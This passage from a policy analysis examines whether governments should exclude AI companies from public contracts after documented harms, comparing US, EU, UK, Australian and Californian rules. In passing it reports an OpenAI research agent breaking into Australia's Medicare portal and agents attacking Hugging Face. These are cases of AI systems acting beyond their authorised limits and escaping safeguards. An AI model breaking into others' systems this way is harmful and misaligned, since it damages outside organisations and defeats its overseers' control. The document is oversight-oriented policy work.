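The Australian government had a more direct reason than most buyers to reconsider its purchases, because an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare data portal. Its announced response has dealt with cybersecurity and regulation, not purchasing. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) lists a taskforce, a rapid review by government agencies and fresh support for AI safety legislation in 2027. The review covers the country's AI governance and laws, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026) reports that the government will also retire its vulnerable computer systems sooner.

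None of these measures restricts what agencies buy from OpenAI. Agencies may have changed their purchases without announcing it.

The Commonwealth Procurement Rules would have given Australian agencies some basis for excluding OpenAI. Under the rules, agencies should not benefit from supplier practices that may be dishonest, unethical or unsafe. They can also exclude a bidder for false declarations or for significant failures under an earlier contract. But the agent was doing internal research for OpenAI, not working under an Australian contract, and it lacked the safeguards of the company's public models. An agency would have to argue that running such an agent with internet access was itself an unsafe practice.

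It could also cite OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach. The company's security team had recorded the breach by August 12 but did not email Services Australia, which runs Medicare, until September 10. OpenAI could reply that it found the incident by reviewing billions of past runs and reported it voluntarily, and that the agency took more than a day to notice the email.

A decision by one agency would not have bound the others. The rules also have no procedure for a company to regain eligibility, because they do not create a standing exclusion.

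### California's order on AI vendors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-5-26 on March 30, 2026, four days after a federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic. The order gave state agencies 120 days, until late July, to recommend new certifications for vendors. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) calls the order legally modest because the certifications only "may be incorporated" into state contracting.

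Vendors would have to attest to their policies and safeguards, and explain them, on three subjects described in the law firm Wiley's *California's AI Executive Order Establishes New Trust and Safety Procurement Standards*:

- the exploitation or distribution of illegal content, such as nonconsensual sexual imagery
- harmful bias in AI models
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including surveillance and limits on free speech

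The first would cover the Grok images almost exactly. None of the three would cover an AI agent that broke into another company's computers, although the order refers to safeguards for public safety generally.

A company could sign the certification truthfully and still have a serious incident, since it would be describing its safeguards rather than promising that they always work. The certification would matter most if the company knew its description was false, because the state could then act against the company for making a misleading statement to win its business.

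Akin's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order lacks the force of law and does not tell agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts. The order itself excludes no one, but Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) reports that it directs agencies to reform the state's rules on contractor responsibility. Those reforms will determine who could exclude an AI company, for how long, and how the company could return.

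The order also directs the state to review federal supply chain risk designations independently. In *California Publishes Executive Order on AI*, Baker Botts interprets this as a sign that California is willing to depart from designations it considers improper, so its agencies could keep buying Claude. A formal debarment would be harder for the state to ignore, because it also applies to federal grants and other assistance that state agencies spend.

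### Would a written misconduct ground make exclusion easier?

| | Ground closest to AI harm | Who decides | Does it bind all buyers? | How a company returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | Any other serious cause affecting present responsibility | Suspending and debarring official | Yes, across the executive branch, with waivers | Shows present responsibility, signs an agreement or waits, generally up to three years |
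| EU directive | Grave professional misconduct | Each buyer | No, unless national law says so | Self-cleaning, or waits up to three years |
| UK | Professional misconduct | Each buyer, or a minister for the national list | Not on this ground | Shows the problem is unlikely to recur, applies for removal or waits up to five years |
| Australia | Unethical or unsafe practices | Each agency | No | No set procedure |
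| California's order | Still to be decided | Still to be decided | Still to be decided | Still to be decided |

A European buyer would have one clear advantage over an American official, because it could cite a rule and a court decision under which misconduct outside the contract counts. The American would have to argue this from a catch-all clause. But the European terms "grave" and "integrity" are nearly as vague as the American term "present responsibility".

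The written grounds also haven't led to many publicly known exclusions. That may be because the AI incidents are recent, or because European buyers depend on the same few American companies as other buyers do.

The EU and American systems differ more in how an excluded company becomes eligible again. The EU's self-cleaning rules make compensation a condition, while an American official weighs restitution as one factor among many. People harmed by a model would therefore have more leverage under the EU rules, if the company wanted public contracts enough to pay.

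The US can better check whether reforms last, because an outside monitor can watch a company for years under an administrative agreement like BP's. A European buyer assesses self-cleaning when the company bids. A small town buying a chatbot is unlikely to have anyone who can judge whether a developer has fixed its safeguards, and the next town would have to repeat the assessment.

Germany has reduced this duplication for some offenses. Its competition authority keeps a national register of them, and a company can apply to have its entry deleted early once it has self-cleaned. After that, public buyers can no longer hold the offense against it. The register covers only specified offenses, such as fraud and cartels, so an AI model's behavior would appear only if it led to a ruling on one of those.

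## Should AI harms affect eligibility, and by what means?

Documented harm is a good reason to question an AI supplier and sometimes to stop using its model. Excluding the whole company makes sense only if the harm shows that the company was dishonest or refused to fix serious faults. People who want stronger measures argue that the government should not pay or endorse careless companies. Opponents answer that officials could misuse the power, and that companies might hide incidents to stay eligible.

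### Why should harm to outsiders count?

Branch, the Public Citizen advocate, writes that the federal government is the largest technology buyer in the world and that its purchases signal which risks are acceptable. When agencies keep using a chatbot that several governments are investigating, he argues, they give it legitimacy and make it harder for American diplomats to promote responsible AI abroad. An agency should therefore consider a supplier's carelessness even if the product it bought works well.

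How far a purchase amounts to an endorsement of a company depends on what the agency buys. Few people will infer anything about Grok's safety from a team using it to summarize invoices. But a school district may well assume that someone has checked a model once the government puts it on a public website such as America.gov or announces a national price deal for it.

Purchasing rules can also change faster than the law. Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI statute, but GSA drafted an AI clause in March 2026 and made it binding about seven months later. The Pentagon buys so much technology that its contract terms can become de facto rules for the industry, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats procurement standards as a way to govern AI, because companies adapt to them to win lucrative contracts. For example, a government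 could give suppliers an easier route to contracts if they met fixed benchmarks for risk assessment.

Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, calls this approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate. A contract binds only the companies and agencies that sign it, and the public has no say in its terms. Many defense AI deals also appear to be other transaction agreements, in which a company has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. She wants Congress and the courts to settle questions such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Daniel Castro also asked who should set the limits on military AI, as summarized in ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026).

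Their criticism is strongest when officials and a company decide in private how the military may use a model. Judging whether a supplier is trustworthy is a narrower task, which the FAR already assigns to officials under published rules. But an eligibility rule cannot protect the public from a developer that sells nothing to the government, so it could add to a safety law but not replace one.

Advocates of eligibility rules also expect the threat of exclusion to push companies to reform, as it arguably did with BP, though how much a company will concede depends on what it stands to lose. Yukins and Drabkin see value in administrative agreements because they let the government keep checking that a company has fixed its problem.

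### How much could an AI company lose?

Direct federal sales are a tiny share of revenue for the largest developers. Anthropic's two-year, $200 million agreement with the Pentagon would bring in $100 million a year if fully spent, while the company reported annualized revenue of about $14 billion in February 2026. OpenAI's agreement had the same ceiling, but the public record showed only about $2 million committed by March 2026, and the company's annualized revenue was already more than $20 billion. The first OneGov deals brought in almost nothing. Grok was priced at 42 cents per organization, so xAI would have received $420 if a thousand federal organizations had bought it. The newer agreements are priced by usage and could be worth much more.

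In court filings, Anthropic predicts far larger losses once other customers react. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* quotes the company's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, who estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue was at risk from Pentagon work alone, and multiple billions across the whole business.

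| What Anthropic could lose | Amount in a year | Share of $14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 Pentagon agreement, fully used | At most about $100 million | 0.7% |
| All Pentagon-related work | "Hundreds of millions", so $200–900 million | 1.4–6.4% |
| Sales across the whole business | "Multiple billions", so at least $2 billion | 14% or more |

The true shares were probably lower, because Anthropic's revenue was growing quickly and the company had an interest in making the harm look large. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that its March injunction had limited the immediate effects, so nobody can compare the forecast with what would have happened without it.

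A direct ban is therefore a weak threat. If a program of outside testing cost Anthropic 1% of its revenue, the company would lose less by giving up the Pentagon agreement. (Federal work may also bring prestige and influence, which these figures leave out.)

A stigma that spreads to other customers could hurt a company enough to change its behavior, but officials cannot control how far it spreads. In his post, Hegseth told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic altogether. An ordinary debarment contains no such order, so Anthropic's estimate is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast of what debarment would cost. Debarment would still do some damage beyond federal contracts. Yukins and Drabkin note that state and local governments often ask bidders about federal debarments and may automatically exclude a bidder that has one.

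Customers also judge for themselves who is at fault when the government drops a company. According to Tillipman, a user boycott helped push Claude to the top of the App Store after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic and signed with OpenAI. An exclusion over a documented harm would probably hurt a company more, since it would confirm a failing customers had already read about.

These figures suggest that the threat of debarment is most useful while it is private. A proposed debarment appears in the government's exclusions database within days, and the company could lose customers even if the official later clears it. With a private letter, an official can use the same threat to obtain records and repairs, and a mistaken suspicion harms the company much less.

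### What are the main objections?

Many specialists in procurement law would start from the rule that exclusion must not be used as punishment. Yukins and Drabkin describe exclusion as a way to manage risk. They say the Defense Department mainly needs to know whether a contractor will deliver what it ordered, on time and at the expected quality. By that measure, a chatbot maker could injure people on a social network and still be a fit supplier.

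The best reply is that harm can reveal how a company makes decisions. If managers ignored a warning about a consumer product, an agency has reason to doubt how they would handle a warning about the product it uses. Branch adds that pausing use does not assume wrongdoing. But he also wants the government's response to send technology companies a message, which comes closer to punishment. An official can rely on his first argument but should not base the decision on sending a message.

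#### Do officials know enough?

Debarring officials usually know more about fraud than about software. Even on labor violations, Yukins and Drabkin advise them to consult the Labor Department, which understands what a violation means. Officials have no equivalent agency to consult about AI. The law firm Wiley's alert *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026) says no federal program comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

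Officials could borrow the expertise they lack, and Congress has begun to provide some. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy law, created a Pentagon team to assess the models the department uses. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) report in *The NDAA* that the team's framework is due in June 2027 and its assessments of major systems in January 2028. The January 2028 deadline does not cover systems with fewer than 500 users a year, although a small group could be using a very powerful model. Until the assessments are finished, a debarring official would have to rely on outside researchers or the company's own engineers.

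#### Could officials use the power against companies they dislike?

The government has already used procurement rules to retaliate against Anthropic, according to a California ruling. CCIA warns that the D.C. Circuit's later decision made the supply chain law "a potentially coercive mechanism". Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a similar but smaller risk in GSA's clause.

Lawmakers have proposed some limits. Representative Sam Liccardo offered an amendment to stop agencies from blacklisting companies that refuse to deploy high-risk technology, but it failed in committee, according to Briefly's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote*. Representative Harriet Hageman's *Rep. Hageman Introduces Bill to Hold Federal Employees Accountable for AI Censorship* describes a bill that would give people a legal remedy when federal employees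 pressure AI companies to filter viewpoints. Neither proposal was designed for a company that has caused a documented harm.

An article in Lawfare argues that a future president should be able to drop xAI if the company refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. This is a persuasive argument for choosing another supplier, but it does not justify declaring a company untrustworthy because it refused.

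The better reply is that officials can already use the FAR's catch-all clause against almost any serious misconduct, so clear criteria for AI would narrow their discretion, though they could still enforce those criteria selectively. Branch says that flaws in other models do not excuse Grok's, and he is right if the question is whether xAI is fit to be a supplier. But an official who pursues one company and ignores a worse incident at another will look biased, and a court may agree.

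#### Would agencies lose tools they need?

Hegseth's January 2026 strategy said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it. Suddenly excluding a developer in such a case could do real damage.

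Agencies have more choice of suppliers than they used to. In May the department announced AI agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, although some of these companies mostly host other developers' models. A suspension would also leave existing contracts running. An agency that still cannot manage without one supplier should pay to keep a second one ready, whether or not it supports exclusion.

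#### Would companies report fewer incidents?

The hardest objection to answer is that procurement rules could discourage developers from being open about their models. Wiley's lawyers suggest that broad reporting rules could make contractors hesitate to share unfinished models with the government. Other developers will have noticed that OpenAI was sued even though it announced the Hugging Face attack and decided to let in outside researchers.

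The FAR's mitigating factors already let officials give credit for prompt disclosure, and officials should also treat concealment as worse than the incident. But promising complete immunity for disclosure would go too far, because a developer could release a model it knew was dangerous and protect itself by reporting the harm quickly.

### Seven measures, from mildest to harshest

| Measure | Legal change needed | What should trigger it | How it could fail |
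|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A statute or a broader contract clause | Any serious harm or escape from safeguards, even in a product the government did not buy | Companies define incidents narrowly, or nobody acts on the reports |
| Special responsibility standard for AI | A FAR amendment, or terms in each solicitation | Any large AI purchase, without waiting for an incident | Paperwork replaces testing, and small firms cannot afford it |
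| Show-cause letter | None | A well-documented incident that raises questions about the company's conduct | The company sends a polished answer that nobody can check |
| Suspension of use for one model | None where GSA's clause applies; otherwise often a contract change | Credible evidence that the agency's version may have the fault | The agency restores the model without testing it, or acts for political reasons |
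| Administrative agreement with outside testing | None | Serious weaknesses that the company admits and agrees to fix | The testers lack access or independence |
| Suspension | None, though a specific cause would help | Adequate evidence of deception or recklessness, and an immediate need to protect the government | Existing subscriptions and small resale deals continue |
| Debarment | None, though a specific cause would help | Proof of such conduct and no convincing reform | The evidence concerns models the company has replaced, or agencies grant waivers |

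#### Incident reporting

The House's draft defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would create a Pentagon program to report, track, analyze and fix AI incidents, according to the summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Wiley's alert says the draft defined incidents to include cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, could foreseeably do so, or operates outside its approved guardrails. A person who reported an incident in good faith would not face adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", but the department could still act on what it found afterward.

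By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Basumallik and colleagues list incident reporting among the provisions in the House and Senate drafts. The House program would cover AI within the department, so it would probably not have covered either the Grok images or the Hugging Face attack.

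Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, have proposed reporting requirements for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Their bill would give these companies 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's parameters, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behavior by a model. The companies would also have to disclose past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions", and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

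That language could well cover the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but two details might weaken the bill. On its 2025 agreement alone, OpenAI would qualify only if officials counted the $200 million ceiling rather than the roughly $2 million committed. The seven-day reporting period also starts only when a company discovers that a problem is material, so a slow internal review could delay a report for months.

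Neither proposal would help civilian agencies. GSA could extend its own clause to cover serious incidents outside federal work and pass the reports to debarring officials. It would need to define "serious" with examples, such as a death, a break-in at another organization or sexual images of a child. Otherwise companies would report every odd answer or decide that nothing qualified.

#### A special standard for AI purchases

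The FAR overhaul removed the section directing contracting officers to write special standards for unusual purchases. Restoring it for AI would be a modest change. Before signing a contract, an agency could then ask whether a developer tests each model for dangerous behavior, can withdraw a faulty version quickly, and has disclosed earlier incidents honestly.

Congress has already ordered something similar for security. Under the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must develop a framework to address threats such as data poisoning and tampering, and apply it to AI contractors through its acquisition rules or similar action. A company could meet those requirements and still sell a chatbot that gave dangerous medical advice.

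Representative Janelle Bynum proposed restricting some defense contracts through the same acquisition rules. Her House *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* concerns an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials", a phrase that suggests a list of what an AI product contains and does. An agency could use such a list to check whether a contractor's software relied on a model that had just failed elsewhere.

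Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will that bias requirements should be understandable to contractors and the "relatively educated public". This is a good test for safety requirements too. A contracting officer can check whether a company is able to withdraw a model within 24 hours, but not whether it has "a responsible AI culture".

In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), Tillipman identifies another difficulty, which is that agencies buy AI in several ways, each with a different balance of rights and leverage. Most often they buy it as ordinary commercial software. A standard in Part 9 would cover those purchases but not other transaction agreements, so the Pentagon would need to write it into those agreements separately.

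#### A show-cause letter

In a show-cause letter, officials should ask the company what it knew before the incident, who approved the release, what it has told its federal customers and what it has changed. They should request the underlying test results and emails as well as a narrative, because the company's lawyers will write it.

OMB could ask agencies to send the company involved a letter after every incident above a fixed level of severity, so that the administration's friends and critics in the industry get the same questions. When an inquiry closes, the official handling it could publish a short notice of the outcome, without releasing trade secrets, so that other agencies know someone has checked.

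#### Suspending use of one model

Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on July 21, 2026, that would make some removals mandatory. It has one Republican co-sponsor, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill page (2026). The *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, or SAFE AI Act, would bar agencies from buying or using an image or video model that failed to meet federal guidance on child sexual abuse material or nonconsensual intimate images. The ban would also cover a model that a federal court had found to have produced child pornography or nonconsensual intimate images of an identifiable adult. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set benchmarks and run a voluntary testing program.

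If GSA or any agency head decided that a model failed, every agency would have 180 days to remove it from its own systems and those of its contractors. Agencies could then no longer reach different decisions about a model's image tools, as they have with Grok. The vendor could avoid removal by fixing the model at its own expense, if officials offered it the chance. GSA would also have to review the products it offers at least every 90 days, starting a year after the law passed.

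The bill has some weaknesses. A state court's finding would not count, although state attorneys general have led the response to the Grok images. The bill provides no hearing before an agency head makes a finding, which could allow political misuse. Six months is a long time to keep a model that produces child abuse images, though an agency with GSA's clause in its contract could act sooner.

Another bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would ban AI from companies linked to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for research, testing and critical missions, according to ExecutiveGov. Warner's bill needs a similar exception for testing. As written, it seems to bar a federal laboratory from running a banned model on its own computers to check whether the vendor has fixed it.

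#### An agreement with outside testing

An official could require a company to undergo outside testing to stay eligible, much as EPA required BP to hire an auditor. The testers would need access to unreleased models, records of failed tests and the engineers who handled them. The researchers who examined the Hugging Face attack had six days and did not assess OpenAI's repairs. A three-year agreement would give a team time to test each repair and retest it after the next model came out.

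The company should pay for the testing, but the agency should approve the testers and receive their findings at the same time as the company. The agreement should base its tests on what a model can do rather than on a particular version, because the company might replace that version within months and have no further obligations.

#### Suspension and debarment

The council that oversees the FAR could add a cause for exclusion that covers AI directly. It might apply to a company that knowingly hid a serious safety failure, or that released a model despite clear evidence of grave danger. Companies would know in advance what conduct could get them excluded, and officials would rely less on the catch-all cause.

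Harm alone should not be grounds for excluding a company from government contracts. Every large developer's models sometimes produce dangerous answers, so if harm were enough, officials could start a case against any of these developers at any time. They would probably ignore most incidents and pursue the companies they already disliked.

### Applying the measures to one incident

Suppose the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) uses a chatbot to answer veterans' questions about their benefits. In March 2027, doctors report that the consumer version of the same model has told several people to stop taking heart medication, and that two of them died. A leaked email shows that the developer's testers found the fault five weeks before release.

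VA should suspend use of the model that day, because veterans are likely to ask it about medication even if the department built it for benefits. VA doesn't need to know whether the company is honest to do this. It should then test its own version with the doctors' questions and restore the service only if the answers are safe. Neither bill would have helped, since Warner's covers images and Banks and Gillibrand's covers Pentagon contractors.

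The leaked email also justifies a show-cause letter. VA's debarring official should first agree with other agencies that VA will lead the case, then ask who read the testers' warning, why the company released the model anyway, and what it told VA about its tests.

If the warning reached only a junior engineer and the company has since changed how it handles such reports, the official should close the inquiry in writing. The two deaths make the incident grave but do not show that the company is untrustworthy now.

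Suppose instead that a senior manager read the warning and went ahead anyway to meet a launch date. If the company admits this and removes the manager from safety decisions, an administrative agreement would be appropriate. The agreement could require outside testers to check every major release for three years and the company to report any medical harm to VA within 72 hours.

Suspension would be right if the company had falsely assured VA in writing that its tests had found no medical faults. The assurance would concern a federal sale, and other agencies might be relying on similar assurances about other models. The official would therefore have a reason to act before the investigation finished, even if engineers had already repaired the fault.

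If the company then withheld its records or kept denying what the email showed, the official should propose debarment. The official could limit the debarment to models that answer questions from the public, so agencies could keep buying the company's transcription software.
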